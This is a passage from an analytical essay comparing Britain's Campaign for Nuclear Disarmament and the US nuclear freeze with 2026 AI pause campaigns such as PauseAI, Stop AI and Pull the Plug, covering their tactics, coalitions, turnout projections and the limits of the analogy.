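The government took CND seriously. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, set up a special unit to argue the case for nuclear deterrence, and MI5, the security service, tapped the phone of a leading CND member. Cathy Massiter, the MI5 officer responsible for watching CND, resigned and said on television in 1985 that CND's political importance had driven her work more than any threat to security.

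CND did not organise the best-known protest of the period. On 5 September 1981 a small group of mostly Welsh women, who had walked 100 miles from Cardiff, chained themselves to the main gate of the American airbase at Greenham Common in Berkshire. They wanted a televised discussion with ministers about the cruise missiles due to arrive there. Johnson (2023), who lived at the camp that followed, recalls in her memoir *Date with history* that the guards taunted them to "stay as long as you want". Some stayed, and after the first winter they made the camp women-only.

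In December 1982 more than 35,000 women surrounded the base and covered its nine-mile fence with family photographs. On New Year's Day some of them climbed in and danced on the half-built missile silos. Similar camps sprang up at other bases in Britain, the rest of Europe and America. In October 1983 about 300,000 people marched in London, one of the largest demonstrations in Britain up to then.

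The first cruise missiles arrived at Greenham the next month. Thatcher had won the June election with a huge majority and did not need to give way. In December women pulled down miles of the fence, and from 1984 activists and local residents followed the missile convoys whenever they left the base for exercises, sometimes pelting the launchers with porridge. The missiles stayed, and the movement began to weaken.

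In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both sides scrapped all their land-based missiles of this class. The United States removed its cruise missiles from Greenham, and the US Air Force had left the base by 1992. The treaty lasted until 2019.

### Who got rid of the missiles?

Shaw regards the treaty as a victory for the protesters and considers the second wave more successful than the first. One reason is that END wanted something achievable in the short term. It was much easier for a government to refuse new missiles than to give up weapons it already had. His other reason is that the British campaigners belonged to a network across Western Europe that put pressure on several host governments at once. He adds that END's larger hope of ending the Cold War, which looked fanciful in 1980,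 suited what Gorbachev wanted a few years later.

An essay on effective activism from the University of Notre Dame (2025) also supports the point about nearer goals. It credits a campaign against American nuclear testing with persuading Congress to cut off funding for tests in 1992, and it recommends combining a distant vision with practical objectives. But Shaw's nearer goal was to stop the missiles from arriving, and the movement failed to do that. It got what it wanted four years later, through a superpower treaty it had no part in negotiating.

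Reagan's admirers therefore credit him, rather than the protesters, for the 1987 agreement. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and the Soviet side refused. They argue that it agreed in 1987 because the American missiles were by then in place and Reagan's wider arms build-up had shown Moscow that it could not keep up. If the protesters had won in 1983, they say, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to give up its SS-20s. NIPP (2025), a study from an American defence think tank, makes the related but more general complaint that disarmament activism affects democracies far more than dictatorships.

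Shaw rejects the claim that the build-up forced the Soviet Union to give in. The argument that the deployment gave the West something to bargain with is harder to dismiss, because the treaty did remove weapons from both sides, and the Soviet Union gave up more of them. But Reagan made his 1981 offer only weeks after enormous demonstrations in European capitals, and he was partly addressing the European public. The protests may have helped prompt him to propose the deal that the deployment later made possible.

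Both accounts depend on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and was willing to make concessions that earlier leaders had refused. Without him the missiles would probably have stayed, however many people marched. Many years later, at a meeting in London, Johnson heard him thank "Greenham women and the peace movement of Europe" for their part in the treaty. His thanks deserve some weight because he signed it, but they were a compliment made long after the event. Meyer proposes a less direct connection, in which protest pushed Reagan back to arms control and this gave Gorbachev room to continue reform at home. That is a reasonable guess, and the evidence supports little beyond it.

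### How historians look for an effect

Scholars cannot settle such questions by asking the people who made the decisions. Officials seldom admit that protesters influenced them, especially on defence, and prefer to say that they made progress despite the demonstrations. Meyer therefore thinks interviews and memoirs are nearly useless here. He proposes to infer influence by tracking doctrine, new weapons, military spending, arms talks and presidential speeches over time, and looking for changes that are hard to explain without the protests. One of his examples is that Reagan's officials talked of prevailing in a nuclear war, but Reagan later declared publicly that nobody could win one.

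This is sensible, but some moderation would probably follow a wave of protest even if the protest did nothing. Meyer himself observes that peace movements tend to grow when governments are spending more and talking more aggressively than usual, and policy often drifts back from an extreme. Anyone who watches enough indicators is also likely to find one that moved in the right direction. Meyer accepts that protest and policy affect each other, and that a movement may have prevented something worse without leaving a visible trace.

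Statistical analysis can partly address the difficulty by weighing several possible causes against each other. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) used this approach, supported by case studies, to study American decisions during the Cold War on whether to enter strategic arms talks. He found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek arms control. This is the best evidence that anti-nuclear movements changed what a government did, but it covers only the American government's willingness to negotiate. It does not show what the negotiations achieved or whether CND influenced the British government.

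Lawrence Wittner, the historian of the worldwide movement, goes much further. In *The Power of Protest*, Wittner (2004) calls the campaign "a potent political force" and looks to it to explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, Wittner (2009) describes public campaigns as "surprisingly effective". The larger claim is hard to prove, because believers in deterrence credit the fear of retaliation instead, and there was no Cold War without protesters to compare. In a later workshop paper on preventing nuclear war, *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) refers in the title only to "some possible indirect connections", which is closer to what anyone can show.

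### Britain's bomb in 2026

Britain still has nuclear weapons, and no government has accepted CND's central demand. The present Labour government, under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, is replacing the submarines that carry the missiles and buying twelve American F-35A jets that can drop nuclear bombs.

When Burnham gave his first conference speech as prime minister, in Liverpool in September 2026, CND put up a 20-foot inflatable mushroom cloud in the city and protesters lay down beneath it as if dead. *Mushroom cloud rises over Liverpool as protesters call on Burnham* (McCarrick, 2026) reports that CND believes American nuclear weapons are back in Britain, at an airbase in Suffolk, and wants Burnham to withdraw permission for them. CND also wants him to cancel the new submarines and spend the money, which it puts at £240 billion or more over thirty years, on health, education and the climate.

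## How AI protest groups use the example, and how far it fits

### Who makes the comparison

AI campaigners rarely mention CND by name. The most direct discussion followed the death in 2022 of Bruce Kent, who ran CND in the first half of the 1980s. An obituary by a member of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, credited CND with being the first mass movement against an existential risk, a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future.

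The writer admired Kent but doubted CND's plan, arguing that British disarmament could help only by inspiring other countries to disarm. That was unlikely to work on governments with no scruples and no interest in world opinion. In 1980 it might have done harm, by strengthening the Soviet Union or by pushing the United States to put more weapons in its other European bases. This argument is a fair criticism of the weakest part of CND's case, but it leaves out CND's claim that the bomb endangered Britain whether or not other countries disarmed too. The writer also complained that protest groups hardly ever estimate what they have achieved.

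AI campaigners do name the American nuclear freeze, the 1980s campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Lovely (2026) recommends it as a model in *Freeze AI!*, an article for the left-wing magazine *The Nation*. The freeze began with a dry four-page paper that Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published in 1980. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical arguments and unilateral measures, whereas her proposal was simple and would bind both sides.

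The freeze was also easy to put on a ballot. Activists in western Massachusetts did so that year, and 59 per cent of voters approved it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later votes covered about a third of the American electorate, and it won almost everywhere. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. Lovely stresses the breadth of the coalition, which included retired admirals, trade unions, pacifists, campaigners for a balanced budget and, above all, the Catholic bishops.

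The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding resolution in 1983, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported a freeze. The freeze campaign is good evidence that a mutual demand can win votes that a unilateral one cannot, but much weaker evidence that winning those votes changes policy.

*National Walkout to Freeze AI*, by the American campaign group Irreplaceable, called on people to walk out on Tuesday 20 October 2026 with the words "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn". The protest on 12 June 1982 was a Saturday march, not a walkout. The group also says that after the march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", but the first American cruise missiles reached Britain seventeen months after the march, and the treaty that removed them came four years after that.

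On 30 November the news site Semafor reported on a campaign to freeze AI development that was modelled on the nuclear freeze movement. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, attacked that choice of model the next day in the conservative *National Review*, quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics in the 1980s argued that a freeze would leave Moscow no reason to give up its SS-20 missiles. That argument applies differently to AI because the leading companies are American. A mutual freeze today would preserve an American lead, which should reassure American critics but gives China less reason to sign.

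Other people draw on anti-nuclear politics without naming either movement. Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican in July 2026 urged leaders to halt the nuclear and AI arms races together and asked the public to mobilise, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026). Other movements also serve as models for AI protest. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes activists who want to copy the climate movement. *Go Mobilize* studies the European protests of the late 1990s against genetically modified crops, which, like AI protests, targeted private firms with large profits at stake.

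### Going first or going together

PauseAI, an international federation of volunteer groups that began in 2023, is the main organisation campaigning for an AI pause. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to the most advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It identifies the race as the obstacle, because companies and countries gain a great deal by developing such AI first. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of the group's organisers, da Rui and Fournes, call a unilateral pause "no long-term answer" and say that PauseAI will never ask for one. They want a treaty that also binds the reckless, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it.

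On this point PauseAI is closer to Bevan, who wanted Britain to bargain with its bomb, than to Priestley, who wanted Britain to give it up first. The difference in technology partly justifies this position. CND could argue that Britain would at least stop being an obvious target if it gave up its bombs, but a country that gave up advanced AI would not be protected from a system that escaped human control elsewhere. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a veteran of multilateral disarmament draws on that career to argue against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. CND was not prepared to wait for disarmament to be agreed multilaterally.

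Some campaigners do ask people to move early. When PauseAI marched in London in February 2026, it demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. A company would give up much less by doing this than by stopping, but somebody would still have to speak first. *Go Mobilize* asks whether protest could bring about a unilateral pause led by the United States within five years, which is closer to CND's demand than anything PauseAI proposes. Such a pause is also more plausible than CND's demand in one respect, because a halt in the United States would stop most of the leading companies, whereas Britain had only a small share of the world's nuclear weapons.

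Like CND, PauseAI's British branch hopes that Britain can influence other countries. It hopes the government could bring them into negotiations, because Britain hosts Google DeepMind and held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that this was not the right approach. If Parliament passed such a ban before other countries acted, Britain would be going first after all, though it would be giving up a technology it does not yet have.

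### Parties, arrests and allies

CND worked through the Labour Party, winning its conference vote in 1960 and losing it a year later. PauseAI UK, by contrast, isn't aligned with any party and deliberately uses neutral language. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. That December it helped arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches.

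This spares PauseAI a defeat like CND's at Blackpool. But it also means that no conference vote could commit a future government to a pause, so the group has to win over MPs one at a time. That may work better for AI than it did for the bomb, since most parties have no fixed position on a pause. PauseAI UK would like 10,000 dedicated volunteers to press their own MPs. In mid-2026 it had about 20 who regularly worked behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who could be relied on to turn up.

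Like Collins, PauseAI opposes breaking the law, and it is stricter about this than CND's own members were. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and shared an interest in direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. They then founded Stop AI in San Francisco. Police arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from its premises. Stop AI also made the news when someone from its legal defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) recounts that the group's momentum then collapsed after one of its founders allegedly assaulted another leader and disappeared.

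PauseAI and Stop AI only partly resemble CND and the Committee of 100. Russell was president of CND while he planned mass law-breaking, and thousands of people supported both organisations. Stop AI is a small group, and PauseAI keeps it separate. This has not fully protected PauseAI. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist with links to Stop AI, and both groups had to issue statements condemning violence. Both faced questions again after an attack on Altman in the spring of 2026. Collins had feared this sort of confusion between CND and the Committee.

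PauseAI's own reasoning does not clearly separate illegal protest from violent protest, and the difference is important. Da Rui and Fournes treat "violent or illegal factions" as a single danger, but the Committee of 100 broke the law while remaining disciplined in its non-violence, and the marches stayed large through its busiest year. They also accept that a healthy movement has room for rebels who push an issue onto the agenda, an idea they take from the strategist Bill Moyer. But they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence or to use tactics that undermine their longer-term aims. This seems sensible for a group whose main asset is its respectability, but the Committee's record does not show that peaceful arrests alone would ruin it.

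PauseAI has been more willing to march with groups that have different aims. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office past King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). The other main organiser was Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set it up a few months before. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes the group as against neither technology nor AI. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about how the country uses AI.

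PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers of protesters in February, but then held separate events. PauseAI rallied for a moratorium on 21 November, and two weeks later Pull the Plug marched with Extinction Rebellion behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* gave misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and the environmental impact of data centres as reasons to come, but not human extinction.

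CND's supporters also disagreed about many things, but they all wanted Britain to give up the bomb, just as the admirals and the bishops all wanted a freeze. The marchers in February shared an opponent but had two demands that could conflict, since an assembly of ordinary people might decide against a pause. Irreplaceable faces the same difficulty on a larger scale because it has signed up nurses, climate groups and consumer campaigners. Its *Our Plan* has already expanded the slogan from a freeze to "a say, a stake, and a slowdown".

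### Numbers, and the wait for a trigger

Da Rui and Fournes see a march mainly as a signal to politicians. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. They argue that politicians already hear good arguments about AI risk but have no voters pushing them to act. One politician's remark is weak evidence for this, since asking for more public support can also be a polite way to avoid acting. But their argument fits what happened to CND in 1961, when its conference votes proved to have little support among voters.

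PauseAI uses four criteria from the sociologist Charles Tilly to judge whether leaders will take notice of a movement: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means that the people involved seem serious and respectable. Da Rui and Fournes expect experienced volunteers who meet politicians to show worthiness, and the wider membership to show numbers, commitment and unity behind one demand.

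CND did well on most of Tilly's test. It had clergymen and famous writers, it drew crowds of 100,000, and people walked 52 miles or went to prison. It was weak on unity, and the test helps to explain why civil disobedience divided it. An arrest is strong proof of commitment, but it can make a movement less respectable and set its members arguing. CND's history also shows a limit of the test, which is that a movement can impress a government and still lose if the government cares more about the policy than about the protesters.

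PauseAI's clearest weakness is low turnout. Its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023, drew two people, including Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK. The branch estimates that attendance has since doubled about every seven months. If 300 people marched at the end of February 2026, that rate gives a little over 700 for 21 November. About 1,000 came, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). This is a rounded figure from a minor news site, but it suggests that attendance was growing at least as fast as the branch estimated.

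Growing from 300 people to a million would take 11.7 doublings, or nearly seven years if each doubling takes seven months. The result depends on the starting figure, and there is no reliable count of the February march. Pull the Plug estimated that 500 people came, but PauseAI's share was probably closer to 150.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Date of a million marchers |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK's estimate, starting from 300 in February 2026 | 7 months | End of 2032 |
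| 300 in February, 1,000 in November | 5 months | Early 2031 |
| 500 in February, 1,000 in November | Almost 9 months | Early 2034 |
| 150 in February, 1,000 in November | Just over 3 months | Mid-2029 |

Miller is right not to take the seven-month figure too literally. Turnout depends heavily on how much work goes into each event, and one protest in early 2025 was small because he was busy. CND's crowds also grew about tenfold between 1958 and 1961, doubling about every eleven months, and then stopped growing.

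Da Rui and Fournes want to reach critical mass within two or three years. At PauseAI UK's rate of growth, 1,000 people would become about 35,000 in three more years, which is between the turnouts at CND's 1959 and 1960 rallies. That is too slow, so PauseAI counts on a triggering event to speed up growth. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the organisers Mark and Paul Engler for a sudden rush of people into a movement, which briefly makes a seemingly hopeless change possible. Only a movement that already has local groups, trained leaders and a clear demand can use such a moment. PauseAI UK imagines a million people marching on Westminster after a serious but survivable AI disaster. Miller has guessed that the chance of such a warning is about 30 per cent.

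A milder version came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Newspapers at the time were full of stories about AI agents that had hacked into companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI within days. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller said outside Downing Street.

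The surge supports PauseAI's view that interest comes in jumps and that an organisation must already exist to make use of it. CND started in a similar way, by taking over a working organisation from the council against nuclear tests. An insider's words were enough to set off the surge without any disaster, which is also encouraging for PauseAI. But signing up takes only a minute. If the figure of 1,000 for the rally two months later is right, at most about one in twenty of those who joined attended.

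A frightening event can also lead people to stop protesting. This seems to have happened after the Cuban missile crisis, when the American and Soviet leaders had shown that they could step back from war. If an AI company contained an accident quickly, or a government promised new rules the next day, the public might likewise conclude that the people in charge could manage the danger.

### Where the technologies differ

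CND's target was a government that owned the weapons, whereas AI campaigners face private companies, which can lose customers and investors to a rival if they stop. Private ownership helps campaigners in one way, because a government that will not bind itself may still be willing to regulate somebody else. The protests against genetically modified crops are an encouraging precedent. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, although the firms that made them had a lot to lose. But shoppers could refuse the food and supermarkets could take it off the shelves within weeks, while an AI company can train its next model without going through a retailer.

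Companies can also slow down without a law. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the dangers of the technology they were building. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which the models improve. Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, responded with a statement headlined *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (Common Dreams, 2026).

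Protest probably deserves little credit for this. Irreplaceable's dated quotations show that Coxon and an Anthropic researcher spoke out on 8 September, an OpenAI researcher on 10 September, Amodei on the 12th and Altman on the 14th. PauseAI's big rally came two months later, in November. The labs made further moves to slow down that same month, but a thousand people in London are unlikely to have caused decisions in San Francisco when the companies' own staff had been warning of extinction since September. Protesters may have made it easier for employees to speak, though that would be as hard to prove as most of the claims about the freeze.

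Time is a greater problem. CND lost its first campaign and shrank for fifteen years, but when it revived it faced the same kind of weapons and the same government policy. Irreplaceable plans to build a base in 2026, make AI an election issue in 2028 and secure binding American rules by January 2030. That schedule is quick for a mass movement but may still be too slow for AI. Da Rui and Fournes add that delay makes the task harder, because governments are building AI into public services and defence, and a state that depends on a company will find that company difficult to restrain.

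Unlike the hydrogen bomb, AI is something hundreds of millions of people use, many of them for their work. Campaigners can therefore sound as if they want to take something useful away, even though a pause on more powerful systems would leave people with the ones they have. PauseAI worries about looking like a group of Luddites for this reason. Daily use also gives people personal reasons for concern, such as their jobs, that the fear of nuclear war never gave them. But the public would lose something if a pause lasted for years and the next systems would have been good ones.

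Finally, CND was campaigning against a weapon that already existed. A. J. P. Taylor could tell an audience in 1958 what the bomb would do to a city, and nobody could dismiss his account as invented. AI campaigners have to describe a system that nobody has built, relying on forecasts that other experts dispute. It helps them that the system is still unbuilt, because, as Shaw said of the missiles of the 1980s, new weapons are easier to refuse than old ones are to give up. But compliance is harder to check. Instruments can detect a nuclear test from the other side of the world, whereas a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. A treaty would need inspectors or a way to track the specialised chips. PauseAI UK thinks tracking is possible because so few companies make them.
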